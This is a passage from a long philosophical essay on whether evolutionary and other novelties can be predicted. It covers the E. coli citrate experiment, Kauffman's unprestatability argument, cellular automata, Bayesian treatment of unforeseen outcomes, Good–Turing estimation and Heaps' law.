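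Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) later identified the final step through genome sequencing. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, they reported that the bacteria had duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a copy of the gene for a citrate transporter next to a promoter, a genetic switch, that is active in the presence of oxygen. An existing part became useful in new conditions, much as Kauffman describes. In The Scientist's *Evolution loves history*, Lenski said the replay study was perhaps the most "clear-cut demonstration" yet of history's role in evolution.

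A group at the University of Idaho disagreed. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, tested whether bacteria would acquire the trait quickly under strong selection pressure. They grew the bacteria with citrate as the only source of carbon, and mutants that could live on it appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, report that the mutants had the same type of genetic change as Lenski's. When the group followed Lenski's protocol but waited a week between transfers, citrate users arose after one or two transfers.

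Minnich and Hovde attribute much of the delay to the strain that Lenski chose. The transporter brings citrate in by pushing out a smaller molecule such as succinate, and a cell grows well on citrate only if it can recover that molecule. Strain K-12 can already do this, but Lenski's strain, B, has a broken regulatory gene and needs a second mutation. Minnich and Hovde put the chance of acquiring both mutations at about 1 in 10¹⁴, and estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by generation 33,000. They take this match as evidence that the low odds explain the delay. The figures match only if 10¹⁴ is the total for all twelve flasks. If each flask had produced that many cells, the same odds would predict success in seven or eight of them.

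Lenski and others reply that results under different conditions are irrelevant to what happened in the flasks. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, thought it was still unclear why the trait had taken so long to evolve, and why only one of the twelve populations had it after 30 years. Some of the disagreement may be over the word "contingent". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) points out that biologists use it both for an unlikely event and for one that depends on an earlier event, after which it may be quite likely. The Idaho experiments are good evidence that the trait evolves easily under strong selection. They are compatible with the replays, in which a population's history changed its chances of evolving the trait under weak selection.

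However this dispute ends, the experiment gives little support to the claim that the possibilities cannot be listed in advance. The citrate was in the flasks from the first day, and another biologist had isolated citrate-using *E. coli* in 1982. Anyone planning the experiment could have listed a population evolving the ability to use citrate as a possible outcome, but would not have known how likely it was or when it would happen.

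### Evolution repeating itself

Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar camera-like eyes independently. The marsupial wolf of Tasmania came to resemble wolves elsewhere, although their lineages had separated long before. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman give both examples themselves, and accept that similar physical and biological constraints probably led to similar results. Biologists also cite the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which have repeatedly diversified on different islands.

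*Evolution*, a 2010 paper that argues that evolution is predictable, adds that archaea and bacteria evolved their flagellar motors independently. This is a problem for Longo and colleagues, who use the bacterial flagellum as one of their three main examples of a function that nobody could have foreseen. If flagellar motors evolved at least twice, a biologist who had seen only one of these groups could have made a good guess about the other.

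Longo and colleagues respond that convergence is unlike a die landing twice on the same face. A die has a known set of faces, so a repeat has a definite probability, but they see no such set for organisms. They add that organisms have also evolved different ways to meet the same need, as when insects take in air through a network of tubes and vertebrates use lungs. They accept that physics plays a larger role where the exchange of matter or energy dominates, as in the branching of lungs and blood vessels.

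Convergent evolution weakens the claim that we can say nothing in advance about what evolution will produce. Light, water and gravity create problems with a limited number of good solutions, so a forecaster can often predict a kind of adaptation even if she can't describe the animal that will have it. It is hard to judge how much she can predict this way, because lists of striking repeats leave out the innovations that happened only once.

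### From unlistable uses to no mathematics

The argument that uses cannot be listed because they have no natural order fails as it stands. Any description of a use is a finite string of letters, so a computer that printed every one-letter string, then every two-letter string, and so on, would eventually print every use that can be described in English. Most of the output would be gibberish, and the computer couldn't pick out the true and useful sentences, but this difficulty in recognizing uses has nothing to do with whether they have a natural order.

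Longo and colleagues partly reply to this by saying that describing new functions may require new names and new meanings. Before any animal could hear, the letters of "hearing" would have meant nothing. But an observer could still have used words that already had meanings to describe an organ that responds to small changes in air pressure. Whether every future function can be paraphrased this way is an open question, and the screwdriver example doesn't settle it.

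Even if every list that people write leaves something out, it doesn't follow that there is some particular use that no list could include, because one forecaster may remember what another forgets. Showing that nobody can finish the list of human preadaptations therefore doesn't identify any one event as structurally unpredictable. The argument from undecidability has the same gap, since a question that one program can't answer may be one that another program can.

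Kauffman's most ambitious claim is that nobody can use mathematics based on set theory to deduce how the biosphere will evolve. Kauffman and Roli (2024) start from the set theory axiom that two sets are equal exactly when they have the same members. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block or of a screwdriver, so nobody can prove that the two collections of uses are the same. They conclude that uses do not form sets. The claim about the biosphere follows, they say, because mathematicians build numbers, equations and geometry from sets.

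But the axiom of extensionality only says what it means for two sets to be equal. It doesn't require anyone to list their members or have a way of checking that they are equal. Turing's theorem is about the set of programs that run forever, even though no algorithm can list them all. To prove that two sets differ, it is enough to find one member that they don't share. For example, the uses of a screwdriver differ from the uses of an engine block, because a screwdriver can be carried in a shirt pocket and used to tighten the screws on a pair of glasses, and an engine block cannot.

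A better version of the argument would rely on vagueness instead of the axiom. If there is no fact about whether something counts as a use until an organism uses it, then "all the uses" may not pick out a definite collection. But "unemployed" also has borderline cases, and economists choose a definition and count the people who meet it. A biologist could similarly define a use as any effect that raises the number of surviving offspring by at least 1% in a stated environment. This would let her use mathematics, but it wouldn't give her a complete forecast, because she would still have to choose the environments.

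Kauffman himself uses mathematics to describe the growth of possibilities. Kauffman and Roli model a system that contains M kinds of molecule. Each group of i kinds can combine to make a new kind, with probability αⁱ, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If we add up the contributions of groups of every size, the expected number of new kinds in one step is

(1 + α)ᴹ − 1

With α = 0.01, a system of 10 kinds gains about 0.1 kinds per step, a system of 100 gains 1.7, and a system of 1,000 gains about 21,000, so growth is slow for a long time and then explosive. The equation can be used to calculate how many new molecules appear, but not what they are or what they do.

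Kauffman reconciles this with his view by distinguishing two types of law. He rejects laws that would entail the particular course of evolution, but accepts what he calls formal cause laws, which describe what to expect from a large class of systems whatever they are made of. He says experiments can test these laws. The distinction makes his position much more defensible, but also weaker than "no mathematics". A forecaster might be able to predict that innovations will come faster without knowing what they will be.

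Others who share his doubts about fixed state spaces want better mathematics. In *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, the neuroscientist Pessoa (2024) argues that models of the brain usually assume a complete list of parts, and that in general nobody can draw up such a list for a living system. He calls for methods in which the set of possible states can grow.

Kauffman's co-authors disagree about how fundamental the limit is. Cortês and colleagues say that the four of them hold a range of views on reductionism, the idea that the laws of elementary particles explain everything else. They grant that, according to quantum mechanics, a complete state space for all the molecules in an amoeba, including every way each molecule could fold, must "exist" in some abstract sense. But they object that nobody knows how to construct it or calculate with it, and that almost none of its states describe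 anything alive.

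## Does a complete physical description settle what is possible?

A state space that includes every possible arrangement of the atoms on Earth would have included fish with swim bladders before any fish existed. Kauffman's co-authors grant that such a space must exist in some abstract sense, at least for the molecules of an amoeba. A defender of the missing-information view can therefore reply that evolution never produces anything the space didn't already include.

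But a list of arrangements doesn't specify which of them belong together. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, with a fixed rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbors. Five live cells in the right shape form a glider, which reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. A complete list of boards includes every board with a glider on it, and the rule determines how each one develops, but neither includes a definition of a glider. A player who wants to forecast a collision without calculating every cell has to notice that many different boards contain a glider.

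The list already contains every board that can occur in this game, but a new way of grouping boards can start to matter. Whether anyone could have specified that grouping beforehand is a separate question.

### Recovering a lost rule

Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*, gave their forecaster less information. They simulate farming and other social systems, and wanted to know whether complexity alone makes such systems impossible to predict. In their first thought experiment, someone builds a cellular automaton, saves some snapshots of it, and forgets the rule. The question is whether she can work out what it would have shown M steps after the last snapshot.

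Rule 110 belongs to the simplest family of automata, in which a rule gives a cell's next value for each of the eight patterns of 0s and 1s that it and its two neighbors can form. This allows 2⁸ = 256 rules, and the forecaster can discard any that don't match her snapshots. In one run, where the hidden rule was Rule 110, the snapshots contained six of the eight patterns, which left her with four rules. All four still gave the same values for some cells several steps ahead. Polhill and colleagues repeated the exercise 4,000 times with different amounts of data, and about 20 cells in the second snapshot were usually enough to identify the rule.

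When several rules survive, the forecaster compares their predictions. Polhill and colleagues distinguish four levels of predictability, using an example with eight surviving rules and cells that can be in state 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| Level | What the eight rules predict for a cell | What the forecaster learns |
|---|---|---|
| Invariable predictability | All eight give 0 | The cell will be 0 |
| Omissive predictability | Some give 0, 1 or 2, but none gives 3 | The cell will not be 3 |
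| Asymmetric unpredictability | Five give 0, and one each gives 1, 2 and 3 | Anything is possible, but 0 is the best guess |
| Symmetric unpredictability | Two give each state | Nothing |

The five-in-eight figure is a degree of belief, because the automaton is deterministic and follows only one of the eight rules. Ruling out a state is useful if somebody hopes for it or fears it.

She can nearly always rule out some complete pictures. The 256 rules can produce at most 256 different pictures from the same starting row, but there are 512 ways to fill nine cells, so at least half of those can't occur. For 100 cells, she can exclude all but 256 of about 10³⁰ pictures. Polhill and colleagues add that a complex system's history limits where it can go next, so a system that could end up in any state would hardly count as complex.

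This guarantee is weaker than it seems. Suppose that cell 50 is on in half of the 256 remaining pictures. The forecaster has excluded almost every picture but still can't tell whether cell 50 is on. People usually care about events like "cell 50 is on", which cover a great many pictures, and the counting argument doesn't show that she can rule out any such event.

Polhill and colleagues also consider a much harder case, in which several Turing machines write on one shared tape. Each machine acts at moments that no algorithm can compute, such as when a radioactive atom decays. The forecaster sees snapshots of the tape but not the machines' programs or positions. Updating just ten cells in an unknown order for ten steps allows (10!)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁶⁵, histories. But the number of possibilities is finite, and the forecaster can still exclude some outcomes. For example, a machine that moves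 one cell at a time can't write on a cell 50 places away within ten steps. Polhill and colleagues conclude that complexity makes prediction intractable, meaning it would take far too long, but not undecidable.

That conclusion doesn't conflict with the undecidability of Rule 110, because Polhill and colleagues ask only about a fixed number of steps ahead, and the undecidable questions are about an endless future. "Intractable" overstates the difficulty of their first experiment. A forecaster can work out the rule from snapshots, because each pattern that appears in one fixes one of the rule's 512 lines. She doesn't have to test all 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) rules in the family of automata that includes the Game of Life, which would be impossible.

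### When a new symbol appears

Polhill and colleagues say the real difficulty lies in what they call wicked systems, which contain many different kinds of parts and create new kinds through their own dynamics. They compare the forecaster's records to the works of Shakespeare, which do not mention smartphones because smartphones did not exist yet.

Suppose that the automaton's hidden rule allows a third value, 2, which has never appeared. A cell and its two neighbors can then form 27 patterns. The forecaster has seen what follows only seven of the eight patterns made of 0s and 1s. The outcomes of the other 20 patterns are unknown to her, so 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules fit her records. The eighth pattern then occurs and produces a 2. If a cell or one of its neighbors is now a 2, a third of those rules give the cell a next value of 0, a third give 1, and a third give 2.

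She could have listed the value 2 as a possible state beforehand. Polhill and colleagues make the same point about their Turing machines, and say that the difficulty therefore lies in the data rather than the computation. No snapshot contained a 2, so she could not learn from the snapshots how 2s behave. Polhill and colleagues call prediction in such systems futile beyond the short term, even if the system is deterministic, though they think a model of the present system could help people notice when it begins to change into something else.

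On the missing-information view, the rule had all 27 lines from the start, and the forecaster simply didn't know the blank ones. But the forecaster couldn't have found them in any record of past or present states, however complete. This kind of novelty is therefore structurally unpredictable for a forecaster who has to learn the rule from history, though not for Laplace's demon, who already knows the rule.

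How far this applies to real novelty depends on the level of description. A smartphone obeys physical laws that also held in Shakespeare's London, and the rule for the Game of Life needs no extra line to produce a glider. If new things are arrangements of old parts, a forecaster who knew the law for the parts would have no blank lines to fill. Social scientists have no such law for farmers or voters. They learn the rules from past behavior, so they are in the same position as the forecaster who has never seen a 2.

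### Two questions about future variables

In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, the physicist Palessandro (2026) assumes that a forecaster knows every microscopic state and the exact law, and asks whether she can specify in advance the variables that a simpler description will need. The paper is a recent preprint and seems to have drawn no published replies yet.

He treats a macroscopic description as a coarse-graining of the microscopic states. There are far more ways to group states than there are states:

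| Binary switches | States | Ways to group the states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,140 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,480,142,147 |
| 5 | 32 | About 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| An endless row | Infinitely many | More than any list can hold |

Kauffman's claim that possibilities are unprestatable, meaning they cannot be stated in advance, divides into two questions. *Formal prestatability* holds if a program can print a list of elementary distinctions that can be combined, finitely many at a time, into every description the problem could require. *Dynamical prestatability* holds if an algorithm can decide, for each distinction on that list, whether it will ever matter.

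For an endless row of switches, no vocabulary is enough to build every possible grouping. A program prints groupings one after another, and there are too many for any such list to include them all, even if the program runs forever. Palessandro warns against reading this result as a proof of Kauffman's claim, because nearly all of these groupings have no apparent physical meaning.

The result is arguably even weaker. A program can print every yes-or-no distinction that a given mathematical language can express, just as it can print every describable use of a screwdriver. It misses only the distinctions that nobody using the language could state even in hindsight, whereas biologists can describe swim bladders in hindsight.

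### The row of switches

In his main result, Palessandro therefore gives the forecaster a complete vocabulary. He imagines an endless row of switches, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, each set to 0 or 1. The forecaster wants to predict only g₀, the readout. The other switches are hidden and never change. At each step, a separate mechanism called the context either selects a hidden switch and copies its value into the readout, or selects no switch and sets the readout to 0.

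Suppose the context is about to choose switch 2, then switch 5, then switch 2 again. The readout will show g₂, g₅ and g₂. To forecast these three steps, the forecaster needs to know g₂ and g₅, and she can treat two rows as identical if they have the same current readout and the same values for those two switches. By definition, a switch matters if she needs it for a forecast of this kind. The vocabulary is complete because every description she could need is a finite selection of switches, and she can name each switch by its number.

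In one version of the model, the context selects switches 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. A forecaster looking two steps ahead needs switches 1 and 2 at first, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. Her description keeps changing, but she can state the whole pattern today, so she already knows that switch 5,000 will eventually matter.

In the other version, the context runs computer programs. It runs one step of one program, then one step of another, and keeps returning to every unfinished program while adding new ones. When program n stops, the context selects switch n once. At all other steps it selects no switch. If program 3 stops early and program 1 much later, she will need switch 3 and then, after a long wait, switch 1. If program 2 runs forever, she will never need switch 2.

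An algorithm that could decide for every n whether switch n will ever matter would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Both versions have the same states, vocabulary, readout and copying rule. Changing only the order in which the context makes its choices removes dynamical prestatability. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) expects parallels between undecidable dynamics and state spaces that expand, but the microscopic state space in Palessandro's model never expands.

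Someone can have the complete list of states, the exact law and every variable that could ever be needed, and still have no general method for deciding which variables to keep. So even if every possible state was already on the list, the list doesn't settle which distinctions among those states will matter.

This claim differs from Kauffman's, however. He says that nobody could have listed the new function of a fish's lung, whereas "switch 5,000" was on Palessandro's list from the start. Kauffman also counts a variable as relevant if it helps an organism survive, which depends on the other organisms that have evolved in the meantime, while in the model a variable is relevant if it helps an observer predict one fixed readout. The model shows that a fixed state space is compatible with undecidable relevance, but it is not evidence that evolution works this way.

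As with Moore's particle, the undecidability arises only when the question has no time limit. The forecaster can calculate which switches will matter by any given date, but she has no general way to establish that a switch will never matter.

### Finite systems

Palessandro proves that both obstacles disappear, in the strict sense, if the system is finite, deterministic and completely specified. Finitely many states can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a program can list every grouping. A context with finitely many states eventually cycles, so a forecaster who follows it until a state repeats can list every switch it will ever select.

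The program-running context is an exception to this result only because it needs more and more memory to track a growing number of programs. Palessandro accepts that a large finite system may still be "operationally unprestatable", because nobody has the time, memory or energy for the search, but he leaves that idea for later work.

Undecidability in an infinite model can have consequences for finite materials. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reports the objection that the theorem about the spectral gap is meaningless because a computer can work out any finite system of quantum spins. But some of the models in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, by Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), change abruptly at a threshold size, like the materials that Bausch and others found. The behavior of each sample is computable, but no algorithm can compute the threshold from the description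 of the material.

The same is true of the switches. Suppose an engineer builds the program-running context with a limited memory, then builds larger and larger versions. For each version, she can find out whether switch 5,000 ever matters. It might not matter at any memory size she tries but matter at a larger one, because program 5,000 needs that much memory to finish. She has no general way to calculate how much memory is enough. The infinite model therefore has consequences for finite systems, but only for series of them that grow without limit. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial", and Palessandro likewise built his context for the purpose.

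### Is the world relevantly infinite?

The finite result applies only to a closed system, and the Earth isn't one. Sunlight and asteroids arrive from outside, so a forecaster would have to include their sources, and then the sources of whatever affects those. Quantum chance would also break the repeating cycle, but the number of states would still be finite. A forecaster who knew the law could therefore still trace every state that the system has any chance of reaching.

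A system that is enlarged far enough becomes the whole universe. In *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, the physicist Davies estimates that the part of the universe that could have affected us contains about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and that its matter has processed at most about that many. He relies on limits that Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* by treating all that matter as one computer. Davies adds that if the density of dark energy stays constant, the universe will never hold more than about 10¹²² bits and has only finitely many states. This limit is uncertain because other cosmological models don't have one. But if Davies is right, the strict obstacles that Palessandro describes never arise in the actual world.

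Davies draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He follows the physicist Rolf Landauer, who thought that physics should not appeal to calculations nobody could carry out. By that standard, a prediction that requires more than 10¹²⁰ bits of processing is impossible even in principle. *Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016) similarly argues that the universe lacks the resources for a Laplacian demon that could analyze even a fairly limited macroscopic system. A machine with 400 bits of memory has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ states, too many for anyone to check. Palessandro's forecaster can search exhaustively because the universe is finite, but by Davies's standard that same finiteness makes the search impossible.

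### Long searches and the words "in principle"

The limit on processing in Davies's standard rises as the universe ages, so a prediction that is impossible in principle today may be possible in a few billion years. Davies accepts this odd consequence.

A more serious problem is that Davies counts possible proteins instead of the computation needed to predict what a protein does. His example is whether we could make that prediction from the laws of physics. A chain of n amino acids has about 10^(1.3n) possible sequences, and if each amino acid can point in five directions, each sequence has about 10^(0.7n) possible shapes. The total is 10^(2n), which reaches 10¹²⁰ when n is 60. Without the shapes, the threshold is 92. Since a typical small protein has about 100 amino acids, Davies suggests that the powers of proteins may not be deducible from the laws governing their atoms.

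A chemist who wants to know what one protein does doesn't need to examine all the others. Davies grants that there are shortcuts to finding its shape, since real proteins fold much too fast to go through every possibility. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins well above his threshold. It learned from shapes that chemists had already measured, so it doesn't deduce them from atomic laws, but its success shows that the number of candidates is a poor measure of how hard a forecast is. Similarly, listing every way to group the states of seven switches would exceed Davies's limit, even though one short sentence may describe everything the switches do.

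It seems better to reserve "in principle" for obstacles that would remain even for a forecaster with unlimited time and memory. Otherwise the phrase covers both Moore's particle, whose future no amount of computing would settle in every case, and an ordinary computer that is too slow. By this standard, a closed, finite, deterministic system with a known law contains nothing structurally unpredictable to a forecaster outside it. The forecast may still be impossible to compute even using all the matter in the universe, which is just as bad for anyone who has to act on it. Anyone who claims that a particular system is beyond practical prediction should state the available resources and show that no shortcut exists. A large number of possibilities isn't enough to show this, since the Game of Life's family has 10¹⁵⁴ rules but each is a table of only 512 lines.

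## Can an event nobody has described be given a probability?

According to the argument in Scientific American, nobody can compile statistics without a full list of outcomes. This seems to rule out a probability for the catch-all, "something not on the list". Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and many practising forecasters think a forecaster can still assign it a probability. Economists were arguing about similar questions long before Kauffman wrote about evolution.

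### Knight, Shackle and the incomplete list

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where the odds can be measured, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows from experience roughly what share will, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases without enough similar ones to count, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed. People still form opinions about these cases, but they have no frequency to check their opinions against.

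Knight's problem can arise even when the list of outcomes is complete, as it is when the new business will either make money or not. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle was later more concerned with the list itself. Probabilities must add up to one, so anyone who thinks of a new outcome has to take its probability from the old ones, even if she has learned nothing that counts against them. Shackle preferred to measure how much each outcome would surprise her. Several rival outcomes can be entirely unsurprising at once, and she can add another without changing the rest.

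The usual Bayesian answer goes back to Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the next fault in a power station is of a kind that isn't in the manual. An engineer who thinks 12p is a fair price for the ticket gives this catch-all category a probability of 12%. She doesn't need to describe the fault, as long as she and the seller can agree afterwards on whether it was in the manual.

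Every fault is either in the manual or not, so the engineer's 12% is meaningful even though she can't list the faults it covers. But she can't divide the 12% among faults she hasn't thought of. Her willingness to bet on the number also doesn't make it accurate, and it is hard to know how to change it when evidence arrives.

### What would an unknown theory predict?

To apply Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs to know how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Nobody can calculate this for "some theory that nobody has thought of". Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She orders five dishes, and her test strips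 are positive for all five.

The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But the result was very improbable under both hypotheses, so she starts to suspect that the strips are contaminated and would turn positive on anything. A Bayesian who had put all her probability on the two kinds of kitchen could never come to suspect this, because she would have given contaminated strips a probability of zero, and updating on evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

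Suppose that she had set aside a probability τ for "something else", and let x be the probability of five positives if something else is true. The total probability of the evidence is then

P(E) = (1 − τ) × 0.00016 + τx

where 0.00016 is the average for the two kitchens. Even if she settles on 1% for τ, her conclusion depends almost entirely on x:

| x, the chance of five positives under "something else" | Probability of "something else" after five positives |
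|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| 1/32 (each strip behaves like a coin toss) | 66% |
| 1 (strips always turn positive) | 98% |

"Something else" includes contaminated strips, which make five positives certain, and dead strips, which make them impossible. She can't average over explanations she hasn't imagined.

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that reasoners should not give the catch-all a number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn develop his idea. In one version of their method, τ and x stay in the equations as unknowns. In another, the inspector makes every claim conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has listed. She can't calculate the probability that the kitchen is careless, but she can compare it with the probability that the kitchen is careful, because the unknowns cancel. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she gives that hypothesis part of the catch-all's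 unknown probability and applies the five results she already has. The ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses stays the same.

The ratio is correct, but it wouldn't have helped her much on its own, since it compares two explanations that are probably both wrong. The method also has a technical drawback. Ordinary Bayesians are guaranteed that their forecasts will eventually agree with the true hypothesis if they gave it some probability at the start. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses this guarantee, and offers a revision that keeps a version of it.

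### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached almost the same rule by studying choices. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) ask how a rational person's beliefs should change when she discovers a possibility she was unaware of. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but could not have considered finding a new continent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gave these three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. He then learns that unknown continents are possible, and gives finding one on his next voyage a probability of 20%. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, he should scale the old probabilities down in proportion, to 48%, 24% and 8%, so that India is still twice as probable as turning back, and turning back three times as probable as sinking. Bayes' rule instead strikes out possibilities and scales up those that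 remain.

The rule preserves the ratios, but it doesn't provide the 20%. Karni and Vierø accept this and reply that Bayes' rule doesn't provide anyone's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of their rule as a standard of consistency, but the forecaster still doesn't have the number she wanted.

Philosophers disagree about whether keeping the old ratios is always rational. Suppose a traveller thinks her train is equally likely to be late or on time, and it then occurs to her that the drivers might strike. If by "late" she meant late for any reason, keeping the ratio leaves the two outcomes equally likely, even though she has thought of another way for the train to be late. If she meant late because of a signal fault, the strike is a new outcome, and the total chance of lateness goes up. The result of applying the rule therefore depends on how specifically she first described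 the possibilities.

Oddly, people in Karni and Vierø's early model also went on acting as if their current list was complete, no matter how often they discovered something new. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct this by adding a consequence called "none of the above". In their example, two medicines can each succeed, fail, or have a long-term effect that nobody has foreseen. Five of the nine possible combinations include an unforeseen effect.

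In this model, a person assigns a probability to encountering something unknown and a separate value to how good or bad she expects it to be. Someone who dreads unforeseen side effects may refuse a new drug even if she thinks they are unlikely. As with the ticket on the power station, Karni and Vierø only allow bets that someone can settle. A person can promise to hand over "whatever new consequence turns up" if one does, but she can't promise it for the case where none does, because there would be nothing to hand over.

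A discovery may raise or lower a forecaster's probability that more unknowns remain. Karni and Vierø suggest that explorers who mapped new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, while the discovery of the structure of DNA made people think they had been more ignorant than they had realized. The model is realistic in allowing for both, but it can't be used to predict which will happen without data.

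### Counting the kinds seen once

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. He credited the idea to Alan Turing. Under the Good–Turing estimate, this chance is about equal to the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

Suppose a hospital has 100 incident reports. Many describe falls or wrong doses, but 12 each describe a kind of incident that appears in no other report. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a new kind of incident is 12%.

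To see why, suppose we remove one of the 100 reports at random and look for its kind among the other 99. That kind will be missing only if the report was the only one of its kind, which is true of 12 of the 100. If the next report comes from the same process as the old ones, its kind should be missing from the files about 12% of the time.

Biologists have used a related method to forecast numbers of new species. In the early 1940s the naturalist Steven Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, and he wanted to know how many new species two more years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. A formula that Good and George Toulmin published in 1956 adds the species caught an odd number of times and subtracts the rest:

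118 − 74 + 44 − … ≈ 75

The formula predicts about 75 new species without describing any of them. It becomes unreliable if the new sample is much larger than the old one.

These methods counter the claim that statistics require a full list of outcomes. The hospital only has to recognize when a report doesn't match any earlier one. But its estimate depends on how it sorts the reports. If it treated every detail as a difference, all 100 reports would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. If it sorted them only into "harmful" and "harmless", the estimate would probably be zero. With 100 reports, the estimate could also easily be wrong by several percentage points, and an unseen kind of incident that happens once in 10,000 reports would hardly affect it.

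### How regularly novelties arrive

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, set out to test Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible on records of everyday behavior. They counted how the number of distinct items, D, grew with the total number of items, N. In each set of data it roughly followed

D ∝ N^β

with β below 1. Linguists know this pattern as Heaps' law. The last column of the table is worked out from β.

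| Data | What counts as a novelty | β | Growth in distinct items when the data grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 English texts, 280 million words | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Last.fm, 19 million plays by 1,000 listeners | A listener's first play of an artist | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| The same plays | A listener's first play of a song | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
| Wikipedia edits | An editor's first change to a page | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
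| Del.icio.us, a bookmarking site, 140 million tags | A new tag, or a user's first use of one | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

New words therefore arrive at about 28% of their earlier rate once the collection of texts is ten times as long.

Tria and colleagues explain the pattern with an urn of colored balls. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, records its color, and puts it back with ρ more balls of that color. If the color has never come up before, she also adds ν + 1 balls in colors that weren't in the urn. After t draws and D distinct colors, the chance that the next color is new is

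(N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

where N₀ is the number of balls at the start. If ρ is larger than ν, old colors crowd out new ones, and D grows as t^(ν/ρ). For ν = 5 and ρ = 8, that gives a β of 0.625. If ν is larger, novelties keep arriving at a steady rate. With ν = 10 and ρ = 8, about 18% of draws are new in the long run.

In the model, the set of possibilities grows with every discovery, as Kauffman says it does in nature, but someone who knew ν and ρ could still forecast the rate of novelty. "Something new" can therefore have a definite probability even when the set of possibilities is open-ended. However, Tria and colleagues chose the rule by which the urn grows, and nobody has shown that evolution follows such a rule.

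Most of the novelties in the data also existed before they were counted as new. A song that is new to a listener was already in the catalogue, and most Wikipedia pages existed before a given editor changed them. Tria and colleagues put the texts in random order for their main analysis of English words, so the result can't show whether the rate would have held as the language changed over the centuries.

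Even a reliable average rate may help little in predicting when the next novelty will come. In the data, novelties cluster. For example, a listener who discovers a singer tends to play the rest of the album. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) compares systems that obey Heaps' law and two related laws in similar ways. The runs without any novelty varied in length by orders of magnitude, and their statistics differed from one system to another. A long run without novelty is therefore weak evidence that the novelties have run out.

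### New processes and adversaries

The Good–Turing argument relies on the next report being like one drawn at random from the old reports. This would no longer hold if the hospital bought surgical robots, because the old files contain no robot incidents, and the 12% could then be far too low. Tria and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in their own data. Some Last.fm listeners had copied in whole blocks of music from their computers, which caused jumps in their otherwise smooth curves.

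Adversaries cause a different problem because they choose what the forecaster sees next. Suppose a customs office finds that 12% of its seizures come from hiding places its officers hadn't seen before. A smuggler who learns which places they search will avoid them all, so his chance of using a new one may be close to 100%. Publishing the list would let him do this, much as the red-and-green box can use a forecast to flash the other light. The office can still estimate how often smugglers find new hiding places, but only if it studies the smugglers as well as the seizures.

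In both cases, someone may still give the catch-all a probability by judgment. She would start from the count of past novelties but rely on what she knows about robots or smugglers.

### Taleb, Tetlock and the size of the harm

A good probability may also be the wrong thing to know. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, distinguished yes-or-no bets from real exposures, in which the loss depends on how large the event is (*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, 2013). They later fell out over what this distinction implies for Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

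In forecasting tournaments, people compete to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (*Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014) attribute the success of their winning team, the Good Judgment Project, to training, teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts, and elite groups of "superforecasters". In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called the superforecasting program a masquerade because it seemed to offer tournament skill as a way to assess extreme risks.

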